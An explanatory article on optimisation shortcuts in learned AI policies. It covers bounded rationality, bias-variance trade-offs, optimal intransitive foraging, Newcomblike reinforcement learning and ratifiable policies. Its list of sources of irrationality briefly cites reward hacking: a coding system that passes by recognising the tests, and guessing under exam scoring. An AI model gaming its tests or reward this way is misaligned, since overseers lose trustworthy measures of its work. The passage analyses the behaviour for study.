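# Optimisation shortcuts in learned policies: when efficient reasoning departs from standards of rationality

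## What training selects for, and the standards of rationality it is compared with

An optimisation shortcut is a rule that a machine-learning system learns because the rule scores well in training, although a logician, statistician or decision theorist would not recommend reasoning that way. Modern AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, get nearly all of their behaviour from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure. This procedure does not directly reward following logic or probability theory. The best-scoring computation often follows them anyway, because correct reasoning tends to produce correct answers. When it does not, the system looks irrational by a standard that was not applied in training. Psychologists and economists have argued about the human version of this problem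 since the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### How training changes a policy

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does or says. A chess program's policy takes a position and returns a move. A language model's policy takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In both cases a neural network does the mapping through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights.

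Training requires a score, which can be a loss that measures how bad an output is or a reward that measures how good it is. When a language model learns from text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. Designers tend to use rewards when there is no single correct output to compare with, such as when a model is trained to win a game or write a working program.

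Gradient descent turns the score into a change of weights. Take the smallest possible case, a model with one weight w that predicts y as w times x. Suppose w is 3 and the training example is x = 2, y = 10. The model predicts 6, and if the loss is the squared error, it comes to (10 − 6)² = 16. The derivative of this loss with respect to w is −2x(y − wx) = −16, which means that raising w a little lowers the loss. One gradient step moves w against the derivative by a small multiple, the learning rate, here 0.05:

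w ← 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

The model now predicts 7.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this process over many batches of examples, adjusting all the weights at once each time.

Learning from reward works a little differently, because the system has to try something before anyone can score it. It samples an output a in situation s and receives a reward R. In the simplest version the step then changes the weights θ so as to make that output more probable, in proportion to the reward:

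θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here η is the learning rate, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the output, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a change of weights raises its logarithm fastest. (In practice engineers first subtract a typical reward, so that worse-than-usual outputs become less probable.)

Both updates contain the output, the score and the weights, but no term for whether the computation that produced the output was a sound inference. Two networks that give identical outputs on every training example have identical loss, even if one applies probability theory and the other has memorised a table.

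### The standards

A normative standard is a rule for how one should reason or choose. On one view, such rules derive from logic, probability theory and the like. The philosopher Edward Stein called this view the "standard picture", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* discusses it.

Logical validity is the oldest of these standards. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; so some roses fade quickly" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

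Bayes' rule governs how evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky posed this puzzle. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab hits someone at night, and a witness says it was Blue. Tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Blue is 0.80 × 0.15 / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85), which is 12/29, or about 0.41. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most common answer among several hundred people who tried versions of the puzzle was 0.8. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

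A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence turn out true. Calibration on its own does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

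The other standards concern choice. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Their preferences satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding an option C never reverses their choice between A and B. For example, a customer who picks the small popcorn over the large should not switch to the large because a medium is added.

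Expected-utility maximisation is more ambitious. It assigns each consequence x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks gambles by the average utility that they offer:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility is money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5, and the same stakes with a two-thirds chance of losing are worth nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising a probability-weighted sum of utilities. Preferences must be complete and transitive, and no consequence may be infinitely better than another. Anyone who prefers P to Q must still prefer P when both are mixed with the same chance of any third gamble R. This last condition is also called independence, but it concerns mixing gambles and is not the popcorn rule.

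Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, had doubts about its standards himself. He pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The standard of transitivity has difficult cases too. In models described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an animal trying to gather as much food as possible over time does best by making non-transitive choices, because the options available now can carry information about what will turn up next.

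### Right answers from bad procedures

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. The same method works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A pupil whose homework contained only these four fractions would get full marks by using it, even though it reduces 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2.

A training score therefore evaluates only the conclusion, not the procedure that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less artificial example. Fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a fraud detector that always answers "legitimate" is right more than 97% of the time without examining any transaction. A sound procedure can also lead to a wrong conclusion, since someone who reasons perfectly about the cab puzzle and bets on Green will lose 12 times in 29.

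The same entry separates coherence standards, which require beliefs and choices to fit together according to logic or probability, from accuracy standards, which require correct answers. It adds that meeting one can make it harder to meet the other. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), draws a similar distinction between rational reasoning and rational behaviour, and notes that most tests look at behaviour because it is easier to observe.

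A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation, ignores some of the relevant information, and often gives a good answer. A shortcut is a heuristic that scores well in training because of a regularity there, and fails when that regularity goes away. Cancelling digits is a shortcut for the pupil with the unusual homework. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on where it is used, and some heuristics may never be used on a case where they fail.

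### Bounded rationality and the quarrel over heuristics

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. He objected that the rational agent of economic theory has information and computing power that no organism possesses. Calculating the best move in chess exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet some people play chess well. Simon wanted a theory of rational behaviour that assumed only the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means setting a threshold for what is good enough, looking through the options one at a time, and taking the first that reaches it.

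One way to develop the idea is to put the cost of thinking into the sum. In the version that *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives, a rational agent picks the computation c that maximises

max over a of E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of the action a that looks best after the computation, estimated with the probabilities that the computation yields, and the second accounts for the resources the computation used. This explains why Savage's digit of π is not worth working out. It also explains why people seem error-prone to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer scientists. Limited resources force people to use heuristics that sometimes fail, but have also made them good at using the resources they have.

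From the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky studied those failures experimentally, in a programme that became known as "heuristics and biases". They typically found that people answer a hard question by substituting an easier one. For example, people judge how common suicide is in a community by how easily they can recall cases. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) restated their position in fairly mild terms, saying that heuristics are often useful and sometimes lead to characteristic errors.

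The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that statisticians themselves disagree about whether a one-off event has a probability at all, so experimenters were not justified in marking people's judgements about such events wrong. He also argued that the errors disappear when the questions ask for frequencies. The usual test case is Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like an activist. Many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which rewording the problem in terms of frequency reduced the share of subjects who made this error from 77% to 27%.

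Kahneman and Tversky answered that they had reported this effect themselves in 1983, that other errors survive in frequency form, and that only two of the twelve biases in their main early article involved subjective probability. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that the real issue was their narrow idea of sound reasoning, together with heuristics too vague to be proven wrong. Kahneman and Tversky seem to have been right on the narrow factual point. Gigerenzer's lasting contribution was to ask in which environments a given heuristic succeeds and in which it fails, which he called the question of ecological rationality.

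Answering that requires heuristics precise enough to run on a computer. For example, "take-the-best" decides which of two cities is larger by checking cues in order of their past reliability, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and stopping at the first cue that separates the two. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports a comparison across 20 data sets between this rule and multiple regression, the standard statistical method of weighting and adding all the cues. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately and looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

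Investment is another example. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out how to divide money optimally among assets, but he split his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer's *Why Heuristics Work* (2008) describes a study in which none of twelve optimising methods beat this equal split across seven allocation problems. The methods had ten years of data, and by the study's estimate they would need 500 years' worth to beat the equal split with 50 assets.

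### Why a biased rule can predict better

The explanation is statistical and applies to any learner. Let r be the true average outcome in some situation and h the prediction of a rule fitted to a random sample of data. Had the sample been different, h would have been different, so let m be the average of h over all the samples that might have turned up. The expected squared error on a fresh outcome y is then

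E[(y − h)²] = (r − m)² + E[(h − m)²] + noise

or squared bias plus variance plus noise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it, the trick is to write r − h as (r − m) + (m − h), square it and take the average. The cross term drops out because m − h averages to zero. What is left is the error of the typical fit (bias) and the scatter of individual fits around the typical one (variance), and the randomness of y itself adds a noise term that no rule can remove. "Bias" here has nothing to do with prejudice or bad logic.

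A small calculation shows why bias can pay. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1, and each measurement of it carries noise with a variance of 4. One rule reports the average of the measurements, which has no bias. Another reports half the average, which is plainly wrong on principle: its typical answer is 0.5. With two measurements, the honest average has a variance of 2 and so an error of 2. The halved average has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of only 0.5, for a total of 0.75. With 100 measurements the honest average wins, 0.04 against 0.26. The two rules draw level at 12. (Halving helps here because the true value is near zero compared with the noise. If it were 10, halving would be a disaster.)

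Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing by fitting curves. They took a cubic curve as the true pattern of temperature over a year, drew 30 noisy observations from it, and fitted polynomials of various degrees. Although a quadratic is biased because it cannot match a cubic, it predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, which can match the cubic exactly but also fits the noise.

The subtitle of their paper, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, slightly misdescribes their results. When they split up the error of take-the-best in two artificial environments, variance rather than bias explained nearly all of the difference between it and a more elaborate rival. In one environment, take-the-best had no bias and still did worse than the rival. Ignoring information can therefore improve inferences by reducing variance, when data are scarce and the environment suits the rule. Researchers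 dispute how often that happens. Nick Chater and colleagues found that more complex methods, including a neural network, caught up with take-the-best and overtook it once they had enough training data. Brighton then re-ran the comparison, scoring the methods only on cities they had not trained on, and take-the-best did best at every sample size. Someone must also rank the cues before take-the-best can be used, and the count of 2.4 cues does not include that work.

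The formula above holds for squared error. It does not apply as it stands when an answer is simply counted as right or wrong, because bias and variance then combine differently. This limit matters particularly for AI systems.

### Bounded optimality

Simon's satisficing describes what a limited agent might do, but doesn't settle what it *should* do. Russell and Subramanian tried to settle this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), starting with other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, but working out the best action takes time, so no such agent exists in any interesting environment. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually gets the right answer, which in chess might be 10⁵⁰ times too late. An agent could instead choose the best computation for each decision, but choosing among computations is itself a computation, often harder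 than the original problem.

Their own proposal moves the optimisation to the level of the whole program. Fix a machine M, the set L of programs that can run on it, and an environment E. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = the l in L with the highest expected performance on M in E

Russell and Subramanian's standard allows individual actions to be poor and individual inferences to be invalid, as long as no other program that fits on the machine would do better overall. They deliberately put no condition on how the program works internally, so it need not reason logically, or reason at all.

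Bounded optimality is a natural standard for a trained network, because gradient descent also searches among programs of a kind, varying the weights while the architecture stays fixed. But a bounded-optimal program is the *best* one available, and gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find it. Anyone who calls an error bounded-optimal therefore has to show that no other setting of the same weights would have done better. The standard is also easy to misuse. When behaviour doesn't fit the optimal solution to a problem, researchers who explain behaviour this way typically revise the problem, and with enough freedom to choose the goals and limits, they can find a problem for which almost any behaviour is optimal.

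### Four sources of apparent irrationality

When a trained system breaks one of the standards above, there are four places to look for the cause.

1. The objective's own optimum. An agent that earns reward for food gathered over a season makes non-transitive choices, because that is how to gather the most food.
2. Limited resources, meaning capacity, data or training time. A network too small to store how common each disease is diagnoses from the symptoms alone.
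3. A mismeasured reward. A coding system that earns reward when its program passes the tests writes a program that recognises the tests.
4. Imitation of people. A language model trained on human writing answers 80% to the cab puzzle because people do.

Whether a behaviour counts as an objective's own optimum or the result of a mismeasured reward depends on what the designer wanted. On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a model maximises its expected score by guessing when unsure. If the exam's designers wanted the model to say when it was unsure, the fault is in the scoring, which rewards guessing instead.

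Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models look irrational because people judge them by measures other than next-token prediction, the objective they were trained on, and not because they fail at that objective. This fits errors that are optimal under the training objective. It also fits errors learned by imitation, since the most likely next word after a human mistake is often more of the mistake. But the argument is too broad as a general explanation, because a model can also fall short of its own objective for lack of capacity or data, and the wrong answer may look the same from the outside.

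Telling the causes apart takes several kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can establish that the best-scoring policy for an objective violates a standard of rationality, which testing cannot, but it doesn't show whether training ever reaches that policy. With experiments on small networks, researchers can study training more directly. Because they generate the data, they know the correct answers exactly and can exclude human text. They can also vary network size, data and training time one at a time. However, the results may not carry over to systems millions of times larger.

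Behavioural tests on full-size language models show that a departure exists and how large it is, but they provide only weak evidence about its cause. All four sources can produce the same wrong answer, and a right answer to the cab puzzle may only mean that the model's training data included a textbook containing the puzzle. Circuit studies, which trace the computation inside a network, can distinguish a real calculation from a rule that happens to give the right answer, which behavioural tests alone cannot do. They identify the procedure, but usually not why training produced it.

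The way errors change with scale can also help identify their cause. More capacity, data and training time should reduce errors that come from limited resources. They should also bring a policy closer to the optimum of its objective, however odd that optimum is, and make it better at exploiting a mismeasured reward. A policy that imitates people better should copy their mistakes more faithfully. These effects are expected but not guaranteed, and errors in real systems often have several causes.

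The most direct way to test whether a reward causes a behaviour is to correct the reward and retrain from the same starting point. If the behaviour disappears, the old reward was at least part of the cause. If it persists, it may come from imitation, a lack of capacity, or a habit from earlier training that the new reward has few opportunities to correct.

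## Proofs that the best-scoring policy can break rules of rational choice

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modelled a foraging animal mathematically and showed that the best possible policy can make non-transitive choices. When choosing between kinds of prey, the animal can take B over A, C over B and A over C. Biologists had seen such behaviour before. Trimmer said in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that people had assumed the animal was badly adapted to the task or that finding the right answer took too much computation, but neither explanation applies to the animal in the model.

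### How the best forager chooses in a circle

The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* sets out the two premises the result depends on. The foods available now must carry information about which foods will be available soon, and at least one food must take a different length of time to eat from the others.

An invented example shows how these produce a circle. A shorebird eats crabs (A), mussels (B) and shrimps (C). A crab yields 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to open and eat. A mussel yields 6 units in 5 minutes, and a shrimp yields 3 units in 2 minutes. The bird flies for 20 minutes between feeding sites, and it meets three kinds of site equally often:

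- a pool of crabs and mussels, where it can feed for 20 minutes before the tide comes in;
- a pool of mussels and shrimps, where it can also feed for 20 minutes;
- a rock with one crab and one shrimp, where catching either scares the other away.

At the first pool, the bird can gain 20 units by eating two crabs (A) or 24 by eating four mussels (B), so it should choose B. At the second, it can gain 24 units by eating four mussels (B) or 30 by eating ten shrimps (C), so it should choose C.

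The bird gets only one meal on the rock. The crab yields 7 more units than the shrimp but takes 8 more minutes, and whether it is the better choice depends on what else the bird could do with that time. If the bird takes the crab, a round of the three sites yields 24 + 30 + 10 = 64 units in 110 minutes, or 0.58 units a minute. If it takes the shrimp, the round yields 57 units in 102 minutes, or 0.56 a minute, so it should take the crab (A) over the shrimp (C).

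The best fixed ranking of the three foods, C over B over A, brings in about 4% less food than the circle.

The circle depends on both premises. The bird can tell from the pair of foods on offer whether more of the same will follow. When more will follow, it should choose the food with more energy per minute, which favours quick foods. When nothing will follow, it should choose the bigger meal if the extra eating time yields more than its usual 0.58 units per minute. If all three foods took equally long to eat, it should choose the richest one available at every site, and its preferences would not form a circle.

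McNamara and colleagues use a less contrived world than this one. Each food appears and disappears with its own probability, so an option may vanish in the near future, or a better one may come back soon. The best choice depends on both possibilities. Earlier explanations relied on a change in the animal's own state, such as reduced hunger, but the new model doesn't require one.

The same mechanism violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the bird also meets, just as often, a rock with one crab, one mussel and one shrimp, and can again have only one. The crab is now its best choice, giving 0.53 units a minute overall, against 0.52 for the mussel and 0.51 for the shrimp. At a pool with only crabs and mussels, the bird takes the mussel, so adding a shrimp switches its choice from the mussel to the crab, although it doesn't eat the shrimp.

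Nature News lists honeybees, grey jays and hummingbirds among the animals that violate this rule in experiments. The biologist Tanya Latty, who found violations in a slime mould, suggested in the same article that wild animals rarely see all their options at once. They mostly decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, so an experimenter who puts two foods side by side may be testing a habit that suits other conditions. This is plausible, but the model proves only that an optimal forager can break the rules, not that bees break them for this reason. Trimmer also grants that simple error often explains behaviour that looks irrational.

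### Describing the options more fully

The economist Herbert Gintis praised the paper and told Nature News that its results were neither anomalous nor surprising. He argued that the choices only seem to break the rules, because there are more than three options. The shorebird can expect another crab after the one in the pool, but not after the one on the rock. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the paper, makes the same point that someone can prefer A to B when they expect more B later, but not in all circumstances.

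The example bears Gintis out. If each minute costs the bird the 0.58 units that it could have earned elsewhere, its options come out like this:

| What the bird eats | Energy | Minutes | Energy minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shrimps | 30 | 20 | 18.4 |
| Four mussels | 24 | 20 | 12.4 |
| Two crabs | 20 | 20 | 8.4 |
| One crab | 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| One shrimp | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |

This ranking must be consistent, because any agent that maximises a single number ranks complete outcomes by that number, and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

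Transitivity still holds as a claim about complete outcomes. But if an observer may always describe the options more finely, no behaviour can break the rule, since "cherries when the alternative is oranges" can count as a different thing from "cherries when the alternative is apples". Testing whether an agent is consistent therefore requires first deciding which differences between options count.

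In an example from the University of Bristol, an individual prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple. If each fruit takes a different time to handle, these preferences do not determine whether it should choose an orange or an apple. An economist or AI developer who infers a fixed ranking from such choices may therefore predict the next choice wrongly.

The circular policy can also harm the forager itself if its environment changes. If the shorebird moves to a laboratory where every choice is a single meal followed by the same wait, the foods on offer no longer help it predict the future, and there is one best order of the foods. A bird that kept its old habits would lose food. It might also accept a mussel for its crab, a shrimp for its mussel and a crab for its shrimp, giving up a little food each time. This is the standard objection to circular preferences, and it applies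 to the bird's habit only after the move. In machine learning terms, the circular policy is optimal in training and becomes a shortcut under distribution shift.

Circular (intransitive) choices can also come from defects in the chooser. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, by Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, modelled decisions corrupted by random noise in the brain as they form, and found that intransitive choices improved accuracy. Because the cause is a limit on the decision-maker, describing the options more fully would not remove the intransitivity. The forager is the purer example of intransitivity that comes from optimising the objective itself.

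### Newcomb's problem as a training environment

Some environments, unlike the shorebird's, react to what an agent is *likely* to do as well as to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving gets better results. The company then makes all its cars drive carefully. Other drivers find out and start cutting in front of them, so the cars lose far more time than expected from the experiment, and some of the safety benefit is lost too.

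The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process by letting the next state and the reward also depend directly on the probabilities in the agent's policy π. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′, π) instead of R(s, a, s′).

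The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000. An opaque one contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. The puzzle is whether the agent should take only the opaque box or both.

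In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the payoffs are smaller and the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The opaque box then contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always contains 5. So on average

- one-boxing earns 10p
- two-boxing earns 5 + 10p
- the policy as a whole earns p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

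Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing for every value of p. But the policy's total income rises with p, from 5 if the agent always two-boxes to 10 if it always one-boxes.

Now take a value-based learner, which keeps a running estimate Q of what each action earns and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each reward r it updates the estimate for the action it took:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

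where α is a learning rate. Suppose that its policy settles at some value of p. If it keeps trying both actions now and then, its estimates settle at the true averages, 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing. The second is always higher. A learner that in the long run takes only the action with the highest estimate must therefore two-box, so p can only settle at 0.

The numbers along the way look like this:

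| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each comparison between the two actions is accurate, because two-boxing does earn 5 more at that moment. But the estimates leave out that every move towards two-boxing lowers the earnings of both actions.

A learner that explores less can do better. If it starts out one-boxing and never tries two-boxing, it never learns that two-boxing earns more, so it keeps getting 10.

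The learner's behaviour also depends on what the predictor can see. Suppose the predictor instead foresees each individual action, with a fixed probability q of being right. With the same payoffs, one-boxing earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 5q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 10q. If q is above 75%, the same value-based learner should learn to one-box. This version is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the reward depends only on the action. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI. A program can at least pick its actions pseudo-randomly, but someone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

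### The gradient that points the wrong way

Bell and colleagues leave to future work policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly instead of estimating values. But the payoffs in their paper are simple enough that one can work out what these methods would do.

Let a single weight z, the logit, set the probability of one-boxing, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then dp/dz = p(1 − p), and the true derivative of the policy's income is

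d(5 + 5p)/dz = +5p(1 − p)

This is positive, so the learner should raise z. The ordinary policy gradient instead multiplies each reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, and averages. That derivative is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing, so the average is

p · 10p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) · (−p) = −5p(1 − p)

The learner's average update is the same size as the true derivative but has the opposite sign. At p = 0.5, the derivative with respect to z is 1.25, so the average update is −1.25. Subtracting a typical reward first, as engineers usually do, doesn't change this average.

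The error comes from treating the rewards as fixed while the policy changes. In this environment, increasing z also raises the reward for each action, at a rate of 10p(1 − p). Adding this missing term to −5p(1 − p) gives the correct +5p(1 − p).

A learner can avoid the problem by comparing whole policies. If it one-boxes half the time for a while and then 60% of the time, its income rises from 7.5 to 8, which gives it reason to one-box even more often. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies converge on the best policy they consider. They also point to methods that predict income from the policy, though it is unclear how practical these are.

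Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built another alternative, an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment without assigning probabilities to all of them. It picks the policy with the best worst case under those hypotheses. The agent found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The implementation handles only small problems in which the agent's actions don't change its situation, so it is still far from being a method for training large networks.

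### Which agent is irrational?

Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so taking both boxes adds 5 in either case, and causal decision theorists recommend doing that. By their standard, the value-based learner ends up choosing rationally, while the policy with the highest income chooses irrationally every time. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how well off the agent can expect to be, given that it has performed the act. It favours one-boxing in Nozick's original problem, where the predictor is reliable.

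The two theories disagree less when the question is which agent to build. An engineer who chooses the policy before the predictor inspects it can affect what goes into the box, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to build a one-boxer. Once the contents are fixed, though, the same theorist would prefer the machine to take both boxes.

One-boxing, like the circular forager's behaviour, is optimal for its objective but breaks a rule many people accept. The learner's two-boxing is harder to classify. It falls short of the maximum reward because its update rule leaves out part of how the environment works. A bigger network, more data or longer training would not help, the reward measures the right thing, and there is no human behaviour to imitate. A trained system can therefore fail to maximise its reward for reasons other than limited resources.

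### Ratifiable policies and learners that never settle

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability is a best action, given that the agent is following that policy. In symbols, if π(a | s) > 0 then a maximises q_π(a | s), the expected reward of action a in situation s under policy π. The idea comes from ratificationism, the philosophical doctrine that, roughly, a decision is rational only if the agent would still endorse the act on learning that this was its decision. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

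The argument about Newcomb's problem works in general. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it converges to is ratifiable. If the learner stops exploring, the actions it continues to take must still all earn the same, which is a weaker condition. Always one-boxing meets this condition because it involves only one action.

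Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. In one of the paper's examples, the first action always earns 1 more than the second, but the environment heavily penalises any departure from an even mix of the two. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time, so it picks the worse action almost half the time. No value-based learner that meets the theorem's conditions can converge to this policy.

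A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but it need not be a good one. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Three policies are ratifiable. Always choosing a earns 2, and always choosing b earns 1. The third policy chooses a with probability 1/3. It is ratifiable because both actions then earn 2/3 on average, which is less than any other policy earns.

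Sometimes the ratifiable policy also earns the most reward, but the learner still can't reach it. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle from Gibbard and Harper (1976), a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. If the man stays with probability d, and survival is worth 10, staying earns 10(1 − d) and fleeing earns 10d. The policy earns 20d(1 − d), which is highest at d = 0.5. The two actions earn the same only at that point, so it is also the only ratifiable policy.

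An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small, shrinking share of trials, when it chooses at random. It can never settle because it never mixes the two cities evenly. While it mostly stays in Damascus, its estimate for Aleppo rises until it switches, and then its estimate for Damascus rises until it switches back.

A softmax learner can do better because the probability it gives each action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A "temperature", which the learner lowers over time, sets how evenly it spreads its choices. Bell and colleagues tested this on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

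Slow cooling doesn't always lead softmax learners to a ratifiable policy. The paper constructs a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but learners near that mix tend to move away from it. Softmax learners that cool slowly almost surely never converge to it. Something similar seems to happen in a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In five simulated runs, ε-greedy learners swung from one move to another, and each swing took longer than the last. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

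It is unclear how much of this carries over to deployed systems. Bell and colleagues expect policy-dependent rewards to be common when AI systems deal with people. For example, someone may skip a cat video because they know that watching it will fill their recommendations with cats. They also say that most real situations are only partly like this, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions, not its policy. The theorems describe where simple learners can end up but don't establish how large the effect is on a real road.

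### Measuring rationality by lost reward

The circular forager and the one-boxer earn more than any rival while breaking a rule of choice. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure an agent's rationality by its rewards. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure of this kind. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent is deployed. The "rational value loss" of any other action is the difference:

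loss(s, a) = Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a)

Here a° is the perfectly rational action, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the best action is worth 8 and the agent takes one worth 6, it loses 2.

An agent's expected risk is the sum of its expected losses over an episode in deployment. Its empirical risk is the average of the same quantity over the training episodes. Qian and colleagues call the difference the rational risk gap and split it into two parts.

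The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training environment and the deployment environment. For an episode of H steps it is at most

L_s · H · W₁(p₀†, p₀) + H² · L_s(L_p + 1) · W₁(p†, p)

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The first distance compares where episodes start, and the second compares how the environment responds to actions. L_s and L_p are constants that limit how sharply values and states can change. Because of the H², a small change in the environment's responses can matter a lot in a long episode.

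The intrinsic part is a matter of generalisation: the agent has seen only a limited number of training episodes, and its policy was changing while it collected them. With probability at least 1 − δ, this part is at most

L_Π · H√(2 log |A|) + 2 Σ C_h + 3H²√(log(4H/δ) / 2T)

T is the number of training episodes and |A| is the number of possible actions. The constant L_Π measures how far a change of policy can shift the states the agent visits. C_h is the Rademacher complexity at step h, which measures how well the available value functions could fit random noise. The last term shrinks to zero as T grows, but the first term does not depend on T, so the bound does not guarantee that the gap closes.

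The theory predicts that methods for keeping a network simple and training in varied environments will both reduce the gap, and that larger shifts between training and deployment will widen it. Qian and colleagues tested these predictions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, on two small standard problems. In Taxi the agent drives passengers around a grid, and in Cliff Walking it has to reach a goal without falling off an edge. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but not in deployment.

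At the strength that worked best, penalising large weights cut the average gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. The gap grew as the share of random actions in training rose from zero to 70%.

The paper describes its results as fully agreeing with its hypotheses, which is a bit generous. In Cliff Walking, two of the five penalty strengths left the gap almost unchanged, at 204.5 and 206.7, while a weaker penalty than either reduced it to 162.7. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the standard deviation for the unpenalised agent in Taxi was 22.9. The finding about environment shift is more convincing, because the gap follows the size of the shift across several levels.

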